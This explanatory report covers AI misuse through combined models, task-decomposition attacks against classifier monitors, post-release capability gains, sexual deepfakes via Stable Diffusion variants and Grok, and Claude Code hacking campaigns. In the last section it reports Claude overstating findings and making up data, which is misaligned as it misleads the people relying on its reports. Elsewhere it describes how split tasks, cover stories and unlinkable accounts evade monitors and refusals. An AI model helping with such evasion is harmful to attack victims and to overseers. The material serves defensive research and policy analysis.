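A threat model is a precise statement of what an attacker wants and can do. Here the attacker has a set of models, M. Each model m turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A rule r defines success, with r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful thing the attacker wants and r(o) = 0 otherwise.

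The attack proceeds in turns. At turn n, the attacker looks at the record of earlier models, prompts and outputs,

τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)},

and uses it to choose the next model mₙ and the next prompt xₙ. The attacker wins if r(mₙ(xₙ)) = 1, and loses after N turns without success.

Red-teamers usually test the case where M contains only one model. With two models, the attacker can copy the strong model's output into the weak model's prompt. The weak model then works from material that neither it nor the attacker could have produced. A test of the weak model alone doesn't include such prompts, so a clean result doesn't show how the model would respond to them.

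The definition also needs a limit on the attacker's own skill. Without one, an expert could write the harmful output, ask a model to copy it, and count as having misused the model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt consider two limits: the attacker must fix a strategy in advance so that a program can run it, or the task must be one that no human can do. Their experiments mostly use the first limit. They describe their success rates as a lower bound, since an attacker who adapted to each answer might do better.

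### The vulnerable-code experiment

For their first experiment, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced class, with three possible security flaws for each, giving 300 examples. They paired three hosted models from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) with five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral AI. The hosted model wrote the program without being told about any flaw, and the open-weight model then edited the program to add the flaw. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4 judged that the program did its job and contained the flaw.

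Each model also tried the whole task alone, once in a single request and once in the same two steps. The two-step version shows how much of any improvement comes from splitting the task rather than from using a second model.

| Open-weight model | Success alone, one request | Success alone, two steps | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Refusals when paired with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
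| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 0% |

Opus alone never succeeded because it refused every time, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Llama 2 70B refused only 3% of the time when it did both steps itself, so its low score reflects a lack of skill. Opus supplied that skill by doing ordinary, harmless work. The same code from Opus was of little use with Llama 2 13B, which refused to edit it.

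Mixtral gained far less, going from 25% in a single request to 31%. It had less room to improve than Llama 2 70B, but that can't fully explain the small gain, because Mistral 7B started from almost the same level as Mixtral and reached 50%. Neither model refused, and both were editing programs by Opus, so the difference probably arose in the second step. Mixtral may have been worse at inserting a flaw without breaking the program, or GPT-4 may have judged its edits differently, but the paper doesn't show which.

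Mixtral's gain may also be partly due to chance. If the two measurements are independent, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Opus clearly helped with the two-step method, since Mixtral succeeded nearly twice as often when editing Opus's programs as when editing its own (31% against 16%). But Mixtral also had a single-step method that worked almost as well as editing Opus's programs.

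The researchers found the same pattern in other tasks. In one, the weaker model proposed harmless tasks related to a hacking script, a Claude model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as worked examples. Mixtral's success rate on 130 such scripts rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Claude Opus. In another, they combined OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with an open-weight image editor to make nude images of invented adults in unrealistic settings. The combination succeeded 30% of the time, while neither system exceeded 2% alone.

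All these rates are for models that developers have long since replaced, and the coding results depend on GPT-4's judgement. Security experts didn't check the code, and some of the researchers struggled to assess it without a model's help. Mistakes by GPT-4 could explain a gain of 6 points, though a jump from 3% to 43% would be hard to explain that way. The researchers also made only weak attempts to jailbreak Claude, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model for some tasks.

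### Whether harmless help should count

A developer might reasonably object that there is nothing wrong with its model writing a correct, secure program. People also learn to program from textbooks, and people don't usually blame the publisher when a reader uses that skill to commit a crime.

This is a fair point about blame, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what will change as a result. Capability gain measures that. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it as

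Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share a weak, unguarded model completes alone. Using each weak model's better score alone, Opus added about 39 percentage points for a person with Llama 2 70B, but only 6 for a person with Mixtral. The same harmless help therefore mattered a great deal to one attacker and very little to another.

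How much withdrawing a model helps also depends on which other models are available. Without Opus, the person with Llama 2 70B could have turned to Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model, and succeeded 39.0% of the time instead of 42.7%, a difference well within the range of chance. Withdrawing Opus alone would have achieved almost nothing, for much the same reason that withholding GPT-2 stopped being useful once others had replicated it. This argument doesn't apply to a developer whose model is far ahead of the rest.

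Even a large gain doesn't mean the model should refuse. If Opus declined to write secure programs, it would deny help to many honest programmers to hinder a few attackers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt say that developers should weigh an ability's benefits against its risks, and note that a model good at explaining code could also help people find and fix flaws. Developers can look for misuse in other ways, such as monitoring, but this is difficult when every request looks harmless.

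### Judging requests one at a time

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a benchmark to study this problem from the defender's side. They had GPT-4.1 write questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, then kept a question only if weak models usually got it wrong, a well-guarded Claude model refused it, and three capable models agreed on the answer. About 1% of the questions passed, 50 in biology and 15 in cybersecurity. They relied on the models' agreement instead of an expert's answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

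These filters were meant to fix a weakness in the earlier study. According to Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, strong models such as GPT-4o did not refuse the sample tasks that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had published, so an attacker could have asked one of those models to do the whole task.

On the new biology questions, GPT-5 refused almost all direct requests and answered only 1.3% correctly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. When a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% of the questions right. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the parts. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but guessing doesn't explain why splitting the questions worked so much better than jailbreaking.

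The researchers then tested how well Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, could recognise the parts. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on parts of split questions. After the researchers trained it on examples of these attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Split tasks were therefore harder to detect than jailbreaks even for a defender who knew the method in advance.

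When a student and an attacker would ask a question in the same words, no classifier can tell from that question alone which of them is asking. The person's other questions may provide more information.

### Tracking requests over time

The simplest way to use a person's history is to examine their latest requests together, but this works badly if the person also makes many ordinary requests, which soon displace the suspicious ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model read them as a group. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained version of Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Memory seems to help mainly when the model is capable enough to connect the requests.

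An AUC of 0.86 may still be too low for a large service. A provider can tolerate interrupting only a small share of harmless traffic, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses the share of misuse caught at a given false-alarm rate as a key measure. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of this kind.

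The attack used agent software in which a supervisor model directed several worker models. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the workers were copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. On a set of hard security exercises, the supervisor solved none with standard agent software and 37% to 40% when it directed the workers. Each worker received a narrow task that looked like ordinary engineering. A monitor that examined each worker separately caught about 20% of these attacks, but nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

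The researchers' alternative groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group accumulates enough warning signs, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this method caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for the best monitor without memory. Both falsely flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations.

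That is a useful improvement, but far from a solution. At a 1.47% false-alarm rate, the monitor would interrupt about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The simulation was also easier than real use in one respect, because misuse on a popular service is probably much rarer than the simulation's one conversation in 101. The monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns when there were only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, and its advantage over the simpler monitor narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

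Tracking also depends on knowing which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies. When the provider could not link one person's accounts, every policy either failed to stop split tasks or blocked too many harmless requests. Stricter checks on identity or payment would make it harder to open new accounts, but they would also somewhat reduce privacy and access.

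### How a released model gains abilities

A second model can make an old test result out of date, and so can the better ways people find to use the original model without changing it.

Step-by-step prompting is the best-known example. GPT-3 often failed at multiplication when users asked for the answer straight away. In July 2020, soon after GPT-3's release, players of AI Dungeon found that the model did much better if they had a character in the game work through the problem in stages. A language model bases each new word on the text so far, so it can use any intermediate results it has written down. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add them.

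In the post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early user, Zachary Robertson, described splitting the job of adding up a list between two GPT-3 sessions. The method took patience, and GPT-3 still struggled with larger sums, but Robertson thought anyone with a spare hour could reproduce the results. Hobbyists discovered this ability in OpenAI's product by playing the game AI Dungeon. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) credits Robertson and a Twitter user who had been experimenting through the game.

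Academic researchers later named the technique chain-of-thought prompting. In the note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak points out that their paper appeared 19 months after the one introducing GPT-3, and takes this as a sign that tests before release may never be reliable. The discovery itself took less time, since players had made it within about two months. But a tester who relied on published research would have underestimated GPT-3 for more than a year and a half. Another paper, discussed in *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need*, then showed that adding one sentence before each answer was enough to produce the effect.

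#### Putting a number on the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements by how much more computing a developer would have needed to get the same result by training a bigger model. If an improved model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well as an unimproved one trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

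For example, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better on two sets of maths problems with step-by-step prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so training compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9 (540/62). The table gives one example from each of the five categories.

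| Kind of improvement | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other aids | More than 20 on facts and maths; none on translation |
| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | About 9 on several tests; less on others |
| Agent software | A program that has the model plan, act and learn from its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test |
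| Choosing among answers | Writing 100 solutions and submitting the one that a trained checker rates highest | More than 26 on a maths test |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests; more than 67 on harder maths |

The same categories cover many of the changes that matter for misuse. An agent's tools can include standard hacking programs, and fine-tuning includes add-ons that teach an image model a new subject.

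Many of these improvements are cheap. Fine-tuning has typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, so 0.01% would be $5,000. Very few organisations could train such a model, but thousands could afford to improve one if they had access to it.

The estimates are rough, and several are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. Google had also trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier for the smaller one to catch up. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting with newer models. The gains can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques may fix the same weakness. Some of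 the gains are also already built into newer models, because developers have trained models to reason at length before answering since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

People have kept finding improvements, however. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured one directly in 2025 as part of their benchmark. They took an existing method of splitting questions, increased the number of parts, and fine-tuned the small model that did the splitting, using only harmless examples. The share of dangerous biology questions answered correctly with help from OpenAI's o3 rose from 52% to 69%, although o3 had not changed. The average increase across the seven strong models they tried was about 7 percentage points, and o3-mini produced no improvement. A developer could not easily have predicted the effect on o3 from the average.

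### When a test needs repeating

A safety test measures a model together with the prompts, tools and other models that the testers used, so the result may no longer hold if any of these improves. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the best techniques available and treat the result as the minimum the model can do. They also suggest a safety buffer, similar to the margin of safety that NIST recommends. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic added one by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of its attempts.

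The size of the buffer should depend on how much the techniques might improve before the next test. If a developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous and expects an improvement like the one for o3, it should act when the rate reaches about 33%. Davidson and colleagues add that monitoring can reduce the need for a buffer if the developer can respond when it sees people using the model in more dangerous ways.

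Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt recommend that developers continue red-teaming a model for as long as it is in use, because any model that any company releases later could form a harmful combination with it. Nobody can test every combination, since 20 other models and ten kinds of agent software would already give 200 set-ups for each task.

Testing a model with several open-weight partners that differ in both skill and willingness to comply would probably be safer than testing it with only the strongest one. In the paper's experiments, the small Mistral 7B was a more effective partner for Opus than the larger Mixtral, and Llama 2 7B did better than the 13B version, which refused more often.

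A bad result on a later test is most useful for a hosted model, which the provider can still change or withdraw.

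## Sexual deepfakes: open-weight image models and Grok

People have made sexual deepfakes in large numbers with both open-weight and hosted models, so the two can be compared directly. A sexual deepfake is a realistic synthetic image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual way without their consent. From 2022, people made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X made them with Grok, a chatbot that runs on the computers of its developer, xAI.

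### Stable Diffusion's hosted stage

A few months before Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 but kept the model on its own servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked prompts containing explicit terms or celebrities' names, filtered the results and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

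Stability AI also started Stable Diffusion with a hosted stage, but a leak of the weights ended it after 12 days. The company had always planned to publish the weights, so the leak mainly reduced the time it had to look for problems. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

A longer hosted stage would probably have revealed the demand for sexual images of celebrities, since people would have asked for them. It would have been much less likely to reveal how users would target private individuals, because that depended on tools other people built around the weights. One of the first, DreamBooth, came out in September 2022, a month after the weights became public. It could teach the model what a particular person looked like from a few photographs. Users can't attach such a tool to a hosted model unless the provider lets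 them. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer fine-tuning on its own servers before it publishes the weights, and watch what people try to teach the model.

Stability AI's precautions included a licence, a user agreement, a filter that blocked sexual images and a beta test, but the company reported no red-teaming for sexual deepfakes. Nobody can enforce a licence on people who run a model privately, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter. The company had also trained the model on a huge collection of web images that included pornography and, as researchers found in 2023, child sexual abuse material.

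### Variants of real people

Most of the model variants that people made to depict real individuals are small add-on files. Someone trains an add-on on photographs of one person, then uses it with the original model, whose weights stay the same, to make images that look like that person. Training an add-on takes far less computing than retraining the whole model, so a good home computer is enough. Once the maker posts the file, other people can use it without having any photographs or knowing how to train a model.

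In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted these variants on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, by searching for those their makers had labelled "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, four in five of them small add-ons. Together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average.

The label covered lesser-known people as well as film stars. Over 1,000 of the variants had tags suggesting that the person was known from Instagram, and at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The researchers also labelled by hand a separate sample of 2,083 variants from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% depicted women.

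A small group of people uploaded many of the variants on Civitai. One account had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight model. By that December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people.

These figures measure how easily people could get the means to make deepfakes, and are a poor guide to how many they made. Someone who downloads a variant might use it to make thousands of images or none, and many of the images may not be sexual. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants as "sexy" and well under 1% with anything more explicit. But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to hide what a variant was for. The count also leaves out variants that people shared privately.

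Civitai's rule applied only to the images on its pages, so people could post a model variant that could produce sexual images as long as its sample images weren't sexual. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, the site banned all variants made to depict real people. The news site 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the makers of sexual deepfakes. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then saved more than 5,000 of these variants and posted them on Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests.

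Five thousand is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made most of the variants harder to find. But neither site could delete copies that people had already downloaded.

### What filtering the training data achieved

Stability AI tried a stronger safeguard in its next version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, so a user who wanted such images would have to teach the model to make them, which is harder than switching off a filter. The company seems to have dropped this approach with its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues compared how many variants of each version people had labelled as sexual on Civitai.

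| Version | Sexual images in training data | Variants labelled sexual | Sexual variants per other variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had about 1/200 as many sexual variants as version 1, but this exaggerates the effect of the filtering, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The ratios in the last column imply that it had only about 930 other variants, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. The filtering may be one reason so few people adapted it, since some users said they had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual images. But users also complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The ratio, which fell by 59%, is a more conservative measure of the filtering's effect.

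Users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, so a safer version replaces the unsafe one only for users who choose to switch. OpenAI, by contrast, could update DALL-E 2 for everyone at once.

### Ten video models

By 2025, developers were publishing open-weight models that made realistic video. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of these models to see which precautions the developers mentioned. They also wrote to all the developers and got one brief reply.

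| Precaution | Model families whose developers reported it (of ten) |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from the training data | 2 |
| Training the finished model to suppress sexual output | 0 |
| Testing for sexual output | 2 |
| Testing again after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A licence that prohibits sexual deepfakes | 5 |

The most common precaution was therefore one of the weakest. No developer reported testing what its model could do after users fine-tuned it, although fine-tuned variants had been a major source of misuse since 2022.

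Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only documents in English. The precautions that developers did report can also be hard to evaluate. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering the data for its Wan models, and people still used the models heavily to make sexual videos. It gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the filter was weak or users had trained the ability back in.

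The researchers also looked at discussion of Grok's video generator on Reddit in November 2025. A smaller share of the discussion about Grok was sexual than of the discussion about the two open-weight models that people used most for sexual material. A few weeks later, Grok's image editor became the centre of a much larger scandal.

### How the misuse of Grok spread

xAI owns X and has built Grok into it. A user can mention Grok's account under anybody's post, and the chatbot replies in public. xAI had allowed adult content on Grok's separate website since August 2025, and 404 Media had reported that year that Grok would undress women in photographs on X. Such requests became more common during December. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a repost of an article from The Independent.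 CNN reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image tools shortly before the surge, as Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* recounts.

On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. The figures come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

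Users had no safeguard to get around. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that simple, direct requests worked. On X, the request and the resulting image both appeared in public, usually below the original photograph, so using the method also taught it to anyone who read the thread. The jailbreaks of 2023 had taken weeks to spread from forums to prompt-sharing websites. The Guardian reported that some users also coached each other on what to ask for. The same article describes a sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for sexualised images of real women or minors without their consent.

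### How many images

Several groups tried to measure the misuse while it was happening. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images and used a Google model to describe each one. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, scaled up its results from a random sample. For Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images posted in a single day.

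| Source | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
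| Oh | One day's images | Early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |

The newspaper's 41% and the Center's 65% differ because the two groups counted different things. The newspaper counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Chance can't explain the gap, because the Center's random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The newspaper's estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour and the Center's about 11,400, both well above Oh's count.

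The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain because it is based on so few images. Allowing only for sampling error, the true total could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

These totals don't show how many victims there were, because one person may appear in many images and some people were altering pictures of themselves. Indicator noted that adult-content creators seemed to be responsible for a sizeable part of the visible material. The totals also leave out what people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material.

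### X's restrictions

X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before this change and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, the restriction would have cut the number of images by 78%. Subscribers could still make sexual deepfakes, and AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the ability instead of removing it.

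In mid-January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also blocked people from generating such images from scratch in places where they were illegal. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell below 10%. But Conger and colleagues found that users could still get pictures of women in some other close-fitting clothes, and that the new rules did not apply to Grok's app or website.

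Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined how much of the problem remained. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected 2 million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged likely sexual deepfakes, and a person then checked every flagged case. They confirmed 1,526 sexual deepfakes in 50,041 conversations, about 3%. In 57 of these cases, the user presented themselves as the person in the picture.

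That 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier 53%, which included anyone in a swimsuit, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one. They also left out 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. X may have removed some of those images because they were abusive. If all 1,436 conversations had produced sexual deepfakes, the rate would have been just under 6%.

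Their results help explain why the restrictions failed to block some requests. In 75% of the conversations, the request combined two or more kinds of alteration, such as changes to clothing, pose and background. Many of these changes would be harmless in a different picture, and sometimes the sexual element came from a second image the user had attached. A classifier that reads only the words of the latest request will miss such cases, much as monitors miss a harmful task split into innocent parts. Fontana and colleagues recommend that safeguards assess the whole conversation, including its images.

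Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### What regulators did

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, a week before X's first restriction. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom began an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

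Decisions have taken much longer. In October Ofcom said it was now deciding whether X had broken the law. The Commission's case was still open in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a test of whether the EU would enforce its existing rules. The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading verification badges (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

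Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have thought Grok was a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include it. If platforms can leave a feature out of their risk assessments, requiring these assessments won't reveal much about new features.

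Regulators have extended their rules. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect at the start of December.

### What each company could see and undo

xAI had far more control over Grok than Stability AI had over Stable Diffusion after the leak.

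| | Stable Diffusion | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer could see | Public uploads and discussion, but no private use | Every request and every image |
| What outsiders could count | Variants and downloads, but not images | Public posts, but not use of the app or website |
| What the developer could change | Only later versions | The system's behaviour for all users |
| What nobody could take back | Weights, add-ons and images on private computers | Images that people had saved or reposted |

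xAI made poor use of this advantage. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The problem was also public before X acted: Grok's account had posted an acknowledgement on 28 December that it had generated sexualised images of two young girls. X introduced its first restriction 11 or 12 days later. By the newspaper's estimate, Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in the first nine days of the surge. Each day of delay therefore did a great deal of harm that X could not undo by changing the model.

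Better monitoring could also have picked out the worst offenders. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. The researchers could see only a sample of public posts, whereas X could see everything. Banning those nine accounts would have been an easy start, though it would not have solved the problem, since their owners could open new ones and most of the other users had made only one such request in the sample.

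Outsiders did much of the detection instead. They could do so because Grok posted its images publicly, but X still controlled how much they could see. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch complains that X blocked its work on sexual deepfakes. It says the problem on the platform extends well beyond Grok. Fontana and colleagues spread their data collection over ten accounts to reduce the risk that X would block them.

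### Whether this misuse was new

xAI had little excuse for being surprised by this misuse. People had been making sexual deepfakes with AI since 2017, and Stable Diffusion had shown what they would do with a better image generator. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a commitment to identify risks from intimate images made without consent. A tester would have needed only a photograph and one plain request to find the problem.

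The best case for calling this misuse new is that it combined tools that used to be separate. Fontana and colleagues write that someone making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to have to find a suitable tool, get a picture of the person, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. Testing Grok as a private chatbot would have shown that it could undress people in photos, but not that the result would appear under the victim's post, where her followers could see it and copy the request. Still, the same company owned the chatbot and the platform, so it was well placed to foresee this.

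With Grok, the misuse became easier, more visible and more widespread. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, whereas Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in nine days. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than pictures. These figures also don't show that people made more sexual deepfakes with Grok than with open-weight models. Civitai reported that users downloaded 600 million images and videos of all kinds in 2024, and nobody knows how many others people made on their own computers.

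Kamachee and colleagues argue that restricting one model is worthwhile even when others can do the same thing, because small obstacles still matter, especially when many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the copies. The Grok episode supports their argument. Anyone could have downloaded a capable image model for more than three years, but huge numbers of people started making sexual deepfakes only when Grok let them do it with a single sentence. The number of images then fell sharply when X asked users to pay.

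X could have put some of those obstacles back without a new technique. For example, it could have let Grok alter a photograph only at the request of the person who posted it. In Bouchaud's sample, which covered requests of all kinds, 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the original poster. Users could still have saved a woman's photograph and posted it again themselves, but the altered picture would no longer have appeared automatically under her post.

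## Hacking campaigns run through Claude Code, and how monitoring found them

Outsiders detected much of the misuse in the Grok case, but in 2025 Anthropic found two hacking campaigns by examining its own users' activity. The attackers in both used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which writes software, runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose its next step.

### Data extortion by one criminal

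Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to about $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

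Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break in and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic gave no figure for the model's share of the work, but said the model made both tactical and strategic decisions.

Many of the tools Claude Code operated were ordinary. The criminal ran it on a version of Linux made for security testing and gave it a cover story about authorised tests. But Claude Code also wrote new malicious programs and disguised existing ones.

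Anthropic's investigators found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", which means searching for suspicious activity without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic did not say when the criminal started, so the time to detection is unknown. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It also gave partners technical indicators, traces such as internet addresses that help them recognise the same attacker.

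### Espionage against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

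The attackers had built software that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. The copies explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. The software kept a record of progress, so an operation could stop and resume days later.

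People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall.

Nearly all the hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers already use. The attackers' own software mostly connected those programs to Claude.

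Claude's errors slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though attackers will benefit if newer models make fewer of them.

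Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, but gave no start date for this one either. Over the next ten days, it investigated how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

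### An agent that joined known techniques together

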